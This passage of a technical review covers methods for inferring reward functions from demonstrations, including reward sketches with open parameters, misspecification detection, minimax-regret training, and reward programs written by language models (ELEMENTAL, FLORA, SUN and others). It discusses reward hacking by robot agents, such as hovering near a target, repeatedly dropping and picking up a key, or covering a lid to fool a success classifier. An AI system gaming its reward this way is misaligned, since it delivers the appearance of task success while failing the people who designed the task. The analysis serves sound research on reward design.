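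Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of these problems. A sketch is such a restriction. The Door Key sketch has no line for carrying the key, so it cannot express the misleading reward in the example. The result about the expert's policy doesn't automatically apply to sketches, because it requires a set that contains every reward of some fixed size. But Skalse and Abate add that the restricted set has to contain the true reward, which is hard to ensure. Their theory assumes throughout that it does, so it doesn't cover how bad the numbers become when the sketch is missing an event.

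### Detecting that no feature fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried to detect missing features from how well their model fit a person's behaviour. Their robot arm represents what the person wants as a weighted sum of features and infers the weights. Most methods find the weights that explain the behaviour best, but theirs also checks whether any weights explain it well.

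Their model gives a trajectory $x$ with features $\Phi(x)$ a probability of

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')}},$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of a cost and always has length 1. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person keeps the cost low. Other methods fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the weights, and treat a low value for every choice of $\theta$ as a sign that a feature is missing. To make the sum manageable, they replaced the set of all trajectories with a sample of 1,500.

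In their demonstration task, the robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table, the robot assigned a high probability to the right weights with the highest available $\beta$. After a human demonstration of the same behaviour, it favoured the right weights with a somewhat lower $\beta$. A third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the robot's features measured. The robot then spread the probability almost evenly over all weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

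Bobu and colleagues then recruited 12 people to guide a real arm with seven joints. When the participants guided the arm to avoid the laptop, one demonstration gave a high $\beta$ on the correct weights, and all 12 together gave a slightly lower one because some participants were less precise. Bobu and colleagues report that the results support their approach both with and without the relevant feature. But the experiment had only three features and one kind of motion task, which is a much easier setting than a program with guards and counters.

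The method also handles corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. Its test is whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. If $u$ is the push, $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the features equally, $k$ the number of dimensions and $\lambda$ the weight on effort, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}.$$

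Suppose the robot represents only distance from the table, pushes have two dimensions, down and sideways, and $\lambda$ is 1. A push of 3 down and 0.5 sideways gives 2 ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 4. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 2 ÷ (2 × 16), or about 0.06, which suggests the person wanted something other than a lower arm.

The robot turns $\hat\beta$ into a probability that its features explain the push, and roughly multiplies the usual change in the weights by that probability. If the usual rule would raise the weight on staying near the table by 0.3 and the probability is 10%, the weight rises by only 0.03. In an example where a person kept trying to hold a cup upright, the usual rule learned a false preference about the table and made the arm oscillate. The new rule largely avoided both problems, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright. It also needed training data in which Bobu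 and colleagues knew what each person was trying to correct.

Lowering confidence doesn't help if the wrong features fit well. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its set of possible objectives is large. In the wet-floor example, the wrong sketch reproduces all ten demonstrations, so there is no noise to notice.

The error shows up in a second layout, where the gap is dry and the expert likes both routes equally, taking each 47% of the time. Fitting the sketch to this layout alone gives 2.08 for the goal and 0 for the door, the reverse of the values from the wet layout. Fitting it to equal numbers of demonstrations from both layouts gives 1.28 and 0.80. With those values, it predicts that the expert will go through the door 64% of the time in either layout, but the true figures are 80% in the wet layout and 47% in the dry one.

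In this model, the length of the weight vector serves as $\beta$. It falls from 2.08 when each layout is fitted separately to 1.51 when the two are fitted together, and someone could easily attribute the drop to a less careful expert. Comparing the separate fits is more informative, since the two holes swap values between layouts. The comparison still needs enough data, because with ten demonstrations per layout, eight trips through the door against five could be chance.

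### Adding what is missing

Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot stop and ask for clarification when the fit looks poor, meaning that $\beta$ is below a threshold for every choice of weights. The designer of a sketch might respond by adding a line for wet floor with a new hole, ?6. Demonstrations from the wet layout alone are not enough to find the right values, because they establish only that ?1 + ?2 = 2.08 and ?1 + ?6 = 0. The original wrong values still fit, with ?6 at 0. Adding demonstrations from the dry layout fixes ?1 at 2.08, so ?2, for the door, is 0 and ?6, for wet floor, is −2.08.

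Another possibility is a *residual reward*, a learned correction that an algorithm adds to the program's output. The designer doesn't have to know which event is missing, because a neural network can assign a correction to any state. The algorithm would normally penalise large corrections to keep the program from becoming irrelevant.

In the wet layout, the sketch already fits perfectly, so the smallest such correction is 0. If the designer also requires the goal reward to be at least as large as the door reward, the smallest correction that restores a perfect fit is −1.04 on the wet floor, half the true penalty, with both holes at 1.04. With demonstrations from both layouts, the correction reaches −2.08 and the door reward falls to 0.

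Zhou and Li's 2022 algorithm already trains a neural reward alongside the program, and the difference between the two rewards could serve as a residual. But adding this residual to the agent's reward would do more than account for events missing from the program, because the neural reward measures how predictable the expert's actions are.

A correction would also weaken the symbolic constraint. The condition ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 prevents juggling only if no other rewards are involved. If the correction can add as much as 0.05 at each step, the designer needs ?4 + ?5 ≤ −0.1 to rule out a gain over a pick-up and a drop, before discounting. But a correction limited to 0.05 per step is far too small to express a penalty of 2.08 for wet floor, and one large enough to repair the program could also undo its guarantees.

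Bobu and colleagues object to relying on richer structures because even a complex model may omit something a person cares about, and a robot that keeps revising its model to fit new behaviour may overfit to the most recent examples. They regard detection as useful however rich the model is.

Comparing several structures can catch a poor revision, but only if the comparison uses new environments. A sketch with an extra hole can always fit the same demonstrations at least as well as the original, since the new hole can be 0. The ObstructedMaze results show that testing how well agents learn only in the small maze is not enough either. Zhou and Li could rank their structures in the large maze because MiniGrid provides a default reward that measures success. Without such a measure, a person would have to judge the agents' behaviour.

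### Training against many rewards

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead give up the search for a single correct reward. They distinguish *data alignment*, meaning that a reward fits the demonstrations, from *task alignment*, meaning that every acceptable policy earns more under the reward than every unacceptable one. A task-aligned reward doesn't have to match the expert's own reward, and the expert doesn't have to be optimal under it.

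Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), keeps a set of candidate rewards. A reward belongs to the set if the best policy under it beats the expert by no more than a chosen margin. The method then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*:

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in R}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} U_r(\pi') - U_r(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the set of candidate rewards and $U_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The regret is how much less return $\pi$ gets than the best policy for that reward. In training, one policy is trained to get a high return, a second is used to estimate how much return was available, and an adversary searches for the candidate reward that makes the gap largest.

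In the wet-floor example, the expert's true reward and the wrong fitted reward both belong to the set if the margin is at least 0.42. Now let an agent face the layout with the dry gap:

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return under the fitted reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door, go to the goal | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Cross the dry gap, go to the goal | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
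| Unlock the door and stop | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The method chooses the first policy, which makes a needless detour but reaches the goal. An agent trained on the fitted reward alone might stop at the door. The candidate set also includes a reward of 0 everywhere, but it does no harm here because every policy has zero regret under it.

Zhou and Li report that PAGAR did better than conventional imitation learning on complex tasks with few demonstrations, and when agents moved to a different environment. The method doesn't use a sketch or symbolic constraint, only demonstrations, so these tests don't show whether it repairs a faulty program. They suggest adjusting the size of the candidate set according to how well the agent learns, which again requires some way of judging success.

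The theory also assumes that the set contains a task-aligned reward. A sketch with a missing event can meet this condition if reaching the goal is all that matters. In the dry layout, setting ?1 to 2 and ?2 to 0.5 works because both routes to the goal earn at least 2, while stopping at the door earns 0.5. But if the agent must also avoid wet floor, and the wall has a wet gap nearby and a dry one further away, no hole assignment is task-aligned. The sketch gives the same reward for reaching the goal through either gap, and discounting favours the nearer one, so training against every completion of the sketch would send the agent across the wet floor.

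## 2023 to 2026: language models write the structure and data set the numbers

A person wrote each of Zhou and Li's sketches, so it could reward only what that person had thought of. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models, which generate text and code from a written prompt, to write such sketches.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), a user describes in ordinary language what a robot should do, and a language model turns the description into reward parameters. The MuJoCo MPC planner searches in real time for movements with a high reward, and the user can watch the result and correct it. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) has a language model write the whole reward function as code. It trains an agent on each of several candidates, keeps the best ones, and has the model revise them using statistics on each reward component.

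Neither method uses demonstrations. The language model writes the program and sets its open parameters, and the only test of those values is how well an agent performs with them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) criticises Eureka and similar methods for relying on coarse signals such as success rates. A success rate of 40% doesn't show whether the reward lacks a component or gives one too much weight.

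### Features from a model, weights from an expert

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, argue that language models are good at identifying what matters in a task but poorly equipped to decide how much each thing matters. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* makes a similar criticism and optimises the components of a reward separately from their amounts. ELEMENTAL uses a model only to write features and leaves the weights to IRL. It works in a loop:

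1. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, receives the environment's code, a short description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. For walking robots, the successive poses appear in one image. For robot arms, experts pick four key frames. The model returns a Python function that computes a list of features.
2. IRL finds a weight for each feature while an agent trains on the weighted sum.
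3. The system adds up each feature over the agent's trajectories and over the demonstrations. The model receives both lists of totals and revises the feature function, and IRL starts again.

The second step uses the gradient of Ziebart and colleagues, except that the agent's feature totals come from a partly trained agent instead of an exact calculation. After each update, ELEMENTAL rescales the weights so that their sizes add up to 1:

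$$g = \bar\Phi_{\text{expert}} - \bar\Phi_{\text{agent}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_1}.$$

Suppose the features are forward speed and height, and both weights are 0.5. The expert's totals are 50 and 8, and the agent's are 30 and 12. The gap is (20, −4), and dividing it by 24 gives (0.83, −0.17). With a step size α of 0.1, the weights move to 0.58 and 0.48, and rescaling gives 0.55 and 0.45.

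The rescaling keeps the weights finite even when the expert never slips, but it doesn't put the features on a common scale. If the language model's code measured speed in centimetres instead of metres, the gap would be (2,000, −4) and almost the whole update would change the weight on speed. The language model therefore still influences the weights through its choice of units. It also sets any number inside a feature, such as the distance at which a hand counts as touching a handle, because IRL adjusts only the weights.

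Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robots from Isaac Gym, with five demonstrations each. Every task has its own measure of success, and higher is better:

| Task | IRL without the model's features | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | Isaac Gym's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 260.14 |
| BallBalance | 162.06 | 454.18 | 464.40 | 461.90 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
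| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Anymal | −2.22 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −0.03 |
| AllegroHand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 |
| ShadowHand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 |

ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on eight of the nine tasks, by an average of 42.3%. That average counts ShadowHand as a gain of 100%, because Eureka never produced code that ran there. Without ShadowHand, the average is 35%. ELEMENTAL took longer, at 168 minutes per task compared with 68 for Eureka.

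These figures are the best of three runs, so small differences mean little. Removing the third step made every task worse, and AllegroHand fell from 22.97 to 0.02. The value of the pictures is less clear. Without them, ShadowHand fell from 2.71 to 0.03, but with pictures of random behaviour it reached 2.33. Pictures of random behaviour shouldn't help that much, so the difference is probably due largely to chance.

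A language model might also have seen Isaac Gym's rewards in its training data. To check, Chen and colleagues changed the Ant task by reversing the order of the state variables, lowering gravity, or making the robot run backward. ELEMENTAL outperformed Eureka on all three variants, scoring 9.30 to Eureka's 5.62 when the robot had to run backward. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.3%, but that includes the original Ant task, and the average for the three variants alone is 47%.

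The demonstrations came from agents trained with reinforcement learning, so each task already had a working reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ELEMENTAL relies on high-quality demonstrations and leave imperfect ones to future work.

### Numbers from a vote among programs

*R** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) fits the numbers to comparisons instead of demonstrations. It keeps a population of reward functions made of interchangeable modules. A language model rewrites individual functions, and the system swaps modules between them. The language model also writes several *critics*, programs that pick the better of two short pieces of trajectory. The system keeps the pairs on which enough critics agree and adjusts the parameters until the reward function ranks each pair the same way.

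*R** keeps a pair if at least three of five critics agree, according to its lay summary. If every critic had to choose one of the two pieces, three would always agree, so the rule filters out pairs only if critics can also call a tie. Voting helps if the critics make independent mistakes. Five such critics, each right 70% of the time, produce a correct majority 84% of the time. But a language model that misunderstands the task can write the same misunderstanding into all five.

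Li and colleagues report that agents learned faster and succeeded more often with their rewards than with Eureka's on eight manipulation tasks, and that their rewards outperformed human-written ones. An earlier system, in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), similarly corrects the parameters of a model-written reward by comparing rankings of a robot's attempts.

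### From five videos to a potential function

ELEMENTAL computes its features from a simulator's exact state, which a real robot doesn't have. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, which works from video. FLORA also uses the learned program only as the potential function for potential-based shaping. A separate success signal, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, defines the task.

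FLORA first turns video into positions. A person or a detection model marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper, a box and its lid, in one reference image for each type of task. An image-matching model finds the same objects at the start of each episode, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA then expresses the points relative to the objects, so the colour of the box and the position of the camera should make little difference.

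The potential function takes the tracked points $o_t$ and their starting positions $o_0$, and returns a progress value and the current stage of the task. A language model writes its structure, and its thresholds and other coefficients are holes. For opening a box, such a function might look like this:

```
distance = gap between the gripper and the lid
angle    = how far the lid has turned
if distance > ?1:  stage 1, potential = ?2 × (1 − distance / starting distance)
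otherwise:         stage 2, potential = ?2 + (1 − ?2) × angle / ?3
```

Here ?1 is the distance at which the gripper counts as having reached the lid, ?2 is the share of progress credited for reaching it, and ?3 is the angle of a fully open lid.

To fill the holes, FLORA scores each completed function on the demonstrations. GPT-4.1 first divides the task into stages and labels every frame. The score is a weighted sum of three quantities for each demonstration:

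$$J = \sum_{\tau}\big[\lambda_1 C_{\text{stage}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{prog}} + \lambda_3 C_{\text{pbrs}}\big]$$

- $C_{\text{stage}}$ is the share of frames on which the function's stage matches GPT-4.1's label.
- $C_{\text{prog}}$ is the rank correlation between the potential and time, which is 1 if the potential always rises.
- $C_{\text{pbrs}}$ is the share of steps on which the shaping reward, $\gamma\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_t)$, is at least 0.

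*Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best numbers, starting from the language model's first guess. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the hole assignments tried so far, then next tries the assignment whose predicted score plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. It needs no gradient, so it also works on programs with thresholds.

The numerical search uses three of the five demonstrations. FLORA then scores the functions on all five and gives the language model the best ones, with their numbers, scores and plots of the potential. The language model looks for faults in the structure and writes a new batch. The process takes 1 to 8 hours per task and never runs the robot.

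This takes less computation than IRL because FLORA doesn't compare the demonstrations with other things the agent could have done. It also uses less of the information in a demonstration. Anything that rises steadily in five successful videos scores well, whether or not it measures progress. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same points and the same score, the correlation between reward and time on new successful attempts rose from 0.97 to 0.99. But when the network ranked good, partial and random attempts, the correlation with Meta-World's own ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

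The score also favours steady progress. With γ at 0.99, the shaping reward is negative unless a potential of 0.80 rises to about 0.81 in the next frame. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven, with long plateaus while a robot searches or carefully aligns something.

### Milestones

Ordinary shaping has a weakness that Xu and colleagues call potential collapse. The changes in potential cancel over an episode, so only the first and last states affect their sum. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment therefore gets about the same return as one that never touched it.

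FLORA adds a record of the best progress so far. It divides the range of the potential into $K$ equal levels, and $m_t$ is the highest level the robot has reached, which never falls. If $\hat R_k$ is the bonus for level $k$ and $\Psi(m)$ is the sum of the first $m$ bonuses, the full reward is

$$R'_t = R_t + \big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] + \big[\gamma\,\Psi(m_{t+1}) - \Psi(m_t)\big].$$

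Suppose there are four levels worth 0.25 each. A robot that lifts an object to a potential of 0.8 passes three levels. Ignoring discounting, it keeps 0.75 from the last bracket even after dropping the object, while a robot that never tried gets 0.

Xu and colleagues prove that any optimal policy under $R'$ is also optimal under the success signal $R$ alone. They treat $m_t$ as part of the state, which turns the milestones into another case of potential-based shaping.

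### FLORA's results in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated tests used eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of problems for a robot arm. Four tasks were simple and four had several stages. A scripted policy supplied five demonstrations of each. ReWiND, a neural reward model trained on a large robot dataset and the same demonstrations, was the best alternative on most measures.

For each task, Xu and colleagues collected 10 successful attempts, 10 partly successful ones and 10 random ones. They compared each reward model's ranking of these attempts with the ranking from Meta-World's own detailed reward:

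| Test conditions | FLORA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Objects and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera rotated by 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Different colours and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA scored highest in every condition, but its scores fell under every change, so the learned reward is less invariant than the paper's subtitle suggests. Xu and colleagues say the program's rigid structure is the decisive factor in avoiding memorisation. This explanation fits the result under the original conditions, but when objects were moved, the neural network scored 0.52, close to FLORA's 0.57. Removing the step that expresses points relative to the objects lowered FLORA's score further, to 0.47.

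FLORA's results also depend on how varied and how noisy the demonstrations are. On a task called Lever-Pull, its ranking score with moved objects was about 0.92. The score fell to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible starting positions. It was still 0.93 when three of the five demonstrations were noisy, but fell to 0.13 when all five were.

Agents trained with FLORA's reward succeeded 96% of the time on the simple tasks and 42% of the time on the harder ones. On the harder tasks, that was nearly double the success rate of the best alternative. Each result comes from three training runs per task.

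Xu and colleagues then trained a real Franka robot arm on three tasks, starting from 5 demonstrations for the first two and 20 for the third. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts after 20, 40 and 60 minutes:

| Task | Success signal alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

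They also reused the box reward in new conditions without refitting it. After 30 minutes of training, the arm succeeded 20 and 19 times out of 20 with the box in two new positions, 15 times with the camera turned almost 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 times with two different boxes. ReWiND succeeded 10 times with the smaller change of position and at most twice in each of the other cases. This is the strongest evidence in this line of work that numbers fitted to a few demonstrations can be useful outside a simulator, though the tests in new conditions cover only one task.

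### Does shaping eliminate reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't intend. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that hovers near a target instead of placing an object there. They describe their formulation as "eliminating reward hacking by construction".

Shaping does deal with their example. If the robot received the potential itself as a reward, hovering at 0.9 forever would be worth 90 with a discount factor of 0.99, while finishing the task might be worth 1. With shaping, hovering gives a reward of -0.009 per step. The guarantee also holds for a badly written potential, because the shaping terms cancel whatever the function returns. A wrong structure in FLORA should therefore affect only how fast the agent learns, whereas in Zhou and Li's sketches it can change which policy is optimal.

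But the theorem preserves the optimum of the success signal even when that signal is wrong. On the Franka arm, the signal came from a classifier, a model that predicts whether the task is complete. If the classifier also reported success whenever the gripper hid the lid from the camera, covering the lid after two seconds would rank above opening the box after ten, and shaping would preserve that ranking. Changing the program's structure or numbers could not correct this error, because it lies in the classifier, outside the program.

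The theorem assumes that rewards continue indefinitely, and in that setting the milestones add nothing to the return of any trajectory. With γ at 0.99, a robot that jumps to the third level receives 0.7425 at once, then loses 0.0075 at every later step, and the discounted losses add up to 0.7425. The milestones can still help by changing when the agent receives rewards, but they can't make an attempt that drops the object worth more overall than no attempt.

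The guarantee no longer holds if the episode ends before the bonus has been subtracted again. For example, a bold method might open the box 50% of the time and otherwise achieve nothing, while a cautious one opens it 45% of the time and otherwise reaches the third level before losing its grip. The success signal alone favours the bold method, but the total reward favours the cautious one. Without discounting, a success is worth 3 (1 each from the signal, the potential and the milestones) and a failure at the third level is worth 0.75, so the bold method averages 1.5 and the cautious one 1.76. In practice, this depends on whether the training code treats the time limit as the end of the task or as an interruption.

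A robot that trains for an hour is also likely to remain far from an optimal policy. Xu and colleagues concede that FLORA discourages some useful behaviour. For example, the robot has to pull a jammed peg partly out before it can try again, which lowers the potential. If the potential falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the robot loses about 0.21 in reward and gets most of this back only later. Tasks with several valid orders, such as attaching four table legs, have a similar problem if every demonstration uses the same order.

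### Fixed components, other sources of weights

Two other systems from 2026 also keep the components of a reward fixed while they set the weights, but without expert demonstrations.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, let a language model choose the weights. A SUN program divides a task such as opening a drawer into ordered stages. Each stage lists relations that have to hold, such as the gripper lining up with the handle. Every relation $j$ has a cost $c_j$ that measures how far it is from holding, and the progress score within a stage is

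$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If the cost is 0.2 for alignment and 0.8 for moving the drawer, equal weights give a score of 0.5. Tripling the weight on the drawer lowers the score to 0.35 and makes progress on the drawer count for more. The agent earns a progress reward only when the score exceeds its previous best in the stage, so it can't gain reward by undoing and repeating a step. If the success rate in training falls below a set fraction of its peak, training stops and the language model adjusts the weights and the limits on how far the agent may depart from an earlier policy. The language model is not allowed to change the relations, their thresholds or their order. The learned policies succeeded 82.03% of the time on average over nine tasks.

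*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) fits the weights to preferences. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of features and a plausible range for each. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The method then draws random feature totals from those ranges to represent imagined trajectories, and collects preferences between pairs of them.

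Each answer limits the possible weights. Suppose outcome A has 2% of people in a critical condition and a strictness of 3, and outcome B has 5% and a strictness of 1. If the penalties are $a$ per percentage point and $b$ per level of strictness, preferring A means $2a + 3b < 5a + b$, or $b < 1.5a$. The method picks pairs whose ranking varies most across the remaining candidate weights, and each pair differs in at most two features.

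Imagined trajectories can cover situations that an expert avoids. In Door Key, someone could judge whether it is better to reach the goal quickly after dropping the key once or more slowly without dropping it. The answer would help determine ?5, which a careful expert's demonstrations barely constrain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues caution that many imagined trajectories may be physically impossible and that people may find them hard to judge. They didn't test the method with human judges.

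Their experiments test the premise that language models are weak at setting numbers. In a simulated task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient, they gave Gemini 3 a very detailed description of the true reward and had it write the reward function directly. Across 500 trajectories, the rankings by this function and by the true reward had a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.16 when the model got no description. When the model used the same description to judge imagined pairs, the fitted reward reached 0.84. The two reward functions also used different features, so the weights may not explain the whole gain. In a traffic task, direct prompting with the detailed description reached 1.00 for one of the two rewards tested, so the weakness is not universal.

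In a second set of experiments, the preferences came from the true reward. These results are harder to interpret, because the method's trajectories are lists of feature totals, which the true reward can't score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a translation to the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation, which probably makes the method look better than it is. They also compared only rankings and trained no agents on the learned rewards.

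### Who checks the structure

Zhang and colleagues note that a reward program can do exactly what its code specifies and still be misaligned with the intended behaviour. In Zhou and Li's work, the designer wrote the code and could notice a missing line, but when a language model writes the code, something else has to catch the omission.

Suppose the language model writes no feature for wet floor, which the expert in the example walks around. ELEMENTAL looks for errors by comparing feature totals, but these would match, because the earlier sketch without wet floor reproduced the demonstrations exactly. Only the pictures could reveal the puddle to the model. In R*, the critics would have to penalise wet floor, but a language model generates them too. The preference method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't include questions about a feature missing from its list, although a person could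 read the list before answering any questions and notice the omission.

FLORA tests each structure on two demonstrations that the numerical search didn't use. Both show an expert who stays dry, so a potential that leaves out the floor can still score well on them. Even a potential that measured wetness perfectly wouldn't change the optimal policy, because the success signal alone determines it. If that signal doesn't depend on the floor, the expert's detour can affect how the agent learns but not which policy is optimal.

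SUN has the most explicit test. Before the language model writes the program, the system turns the user's instruction into a separate rule for success, such as the drawer being open by a certain distance. A planner then carries out the program in simulation. SUN accepts the program if at least one attempt meets the rule and the program never reports success on an attempt that fails it. The second condition catches programs that stop too early. But requiring only one success is lenient, since a program that works 10% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The rule also covers only what the instruction mentions.

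In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025), people judge the agent's behaviour directly, and their preferences decide which model-written reward functions survive to the next round. A person can object to an agent that walks through a puddle even if no feature, critic or success rule accounts for water, but only if they watch an episode with a puddle in it.

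## 2025 and 2026: inferring whole reward programs from demonstrations

Most of the language-model systems described so far start from a written description of the task. Several recent methods also try to infer the program's structure from an expert's behaviour. A hole in these methods can stand for a guard, an automaton or the whole program, rather than only a number as in Zhou and Li's experiments, so many more programs fit the same demonstrations.

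### One guard left open

In the Door Key sketch, the agent earns ?4 for picking up the key if it has not yet unlocked the door. Suppose the designer leaves that condition open:

```
the agent picked up the key:   pay ?4 if ?6, else 0
```

The missing guard ?6 can use four facts: whether the agent has already picked up the key, dropped it, unlocked the door or closed the door. It can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3⁴ = 81 candidate guards.

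An expert who picks up the key once does so before any of these things has happened. If that pick-up should earn ?4, the guard can't require any of the facts to be true, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 candidates. Some of them are equivalent, because an agent can't pick up the key a second time without having dropped it. The 16 guards amount to four different rules:

| Which pick-ups earn ?4 | Guards with this effect |
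|---|---|
| Only the first | 12 |
| All until the agent unlocks the door (the designer's rule) | 2 |
| All until the agent closes the door | 1 |
| All | 1 |

Every demonstration with a single pick-up fits all four rules equally well, so more demonstrations of this kind don't help choose between them. But the choice affects what a learning agent does. In the original sketch, dropping the key carries no penalty once the door is unlocked. If every pick-up earns ?4, the agent can unlock the door and then gain reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. The constraint ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 still holds, but it no longer prevents this.

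Opening the guards on all five lines gives 81⁵ candidates, or about 3.5 billion, and some of them will fit the data by accident. Suppose the data consist of eight expert trajectories and eight others, and a program unrelated to the task has a 50% chance of sorting each one correctly. It then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of sorting all 16 correctly, so about 53,000 of 3.5 billion such programs would fit perfectly. Real programs don't sort trajectories at random, but a search this large still needs either more data or a good reason to prefer some programs over others.

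A hole can also stand for a formula inside a fixed method. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still trains an agent against a discriminator but leaves open the formula that turns the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward. For example, when $D$ is 0.75, the reward is 1.39 under −log(1 − $D$) and −0.29 under log $D$. A language model combines pairs of existing formulas into new ones, and the search, which uses 10 demonstrations per task, keeps the formulas that train agents to behave most like the expert.

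Even the event predicates can be open. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) searches for programs that detect events such as collisions in a physics simulator's output, though it doesn't use expert demonstrations.

### Inferring the automaton

In a 2025 paper, Shehab and colleagues infer a reward machine's states and transitions as well as its rewards. In one test, a robot patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid in the order A, B, C, D. From the same square, it heads for B if it has visited only A, and for C if it has visited A and B. The expert's action probabilities depend only on the square and the machine state, so if they differ in the same square after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states.

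The algorithm collects such pairs of histories, which Shehab and colleagues call *negative examples*. A logic solver then looks for an automaton that sends the two histories in each pair to different machine states, starting with one state and adding more until it finds a solution. Finally, ordinary IRL finds rewards for the transitions.

An automaton with four states and four room labels has 16 transitions with four possible destinations each, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible structures. Given the expert's policy after every history of up to six labels, the solver found six solutions, all of which were the correct structure with its states renamed.

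Shehab and colleagues prove that the method recovers a reward machine up to *policy equivalence*, meaning that the recovered machine leads to the same behaviour as the true one after every history in the given environment. Its rewards can still differ from the true ones, and it can lead to different behaviour in another environment. The proof requires histories as long as the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of machine states. For the patrol task this length is 16 × 4² = 256, though histories of length six were enough in practice.

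The proof also assumes that the algorithm knows the environment's transition probabilities, the label of every square and the expert's exact action probabilities. Recorded demonstrations only give estimates of the action probabilities. In a finite sample, the estimates of two equal probabilities will usually differ slightly, so without some tolerance, the algorithm would separate histories that belong together.

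*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), a follow-up, treats the labels as unknown too. The algorithm must infer which squares belong to the same room, which is similar to leaving the event predicates in Door Key open. With the first square's label fixed, the patrol grid has 4¹⁵ (about 1.1 billion) possible labellings for each of the 4.3 billion structures.

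The expert's policy over histories of up to nine steps was still enough to recover the right machine and labels, apart from renaming. But these histories produced 414 million negative examples, nearly 25 GB of data, and the solver used only a sample of them. In a second task, a robot carries goods from a pick-up point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Histories of up to three steps left more than 150,000 candidate machines, while histories of up to nine steps left 12, all equivalent.

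To reduce the amount of data needed, Shehab and colleagues let the algorithm choose which histories to test. It looks for two histories that about half of the remaining candidates send to the same machine state and the other half send to different states, then checks how the expert acts after each. If the expert acts differently, the candidates that sent both histories to the same state are wrong. On the patrol task, this method reached the right set of solutions in 29 of 30 trials with about 292,000 negative examples, while randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates. The method needs an expert who can show what they would do after any history the algorithm picks, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough.

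### GRACE: reward code from examples

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a method from Apple, leaves the whole program open. It has three steps:

1. A language model sees some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions in Python.
2. An evolutionary search improves them. In each generation, it selects functions, favouring the better ones, and gives the model their code along with states they scored badly. The model rewrites the code, and the best functions from the old and new sets survive.
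3. An agent trains on the best function for a limited time. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search continues.

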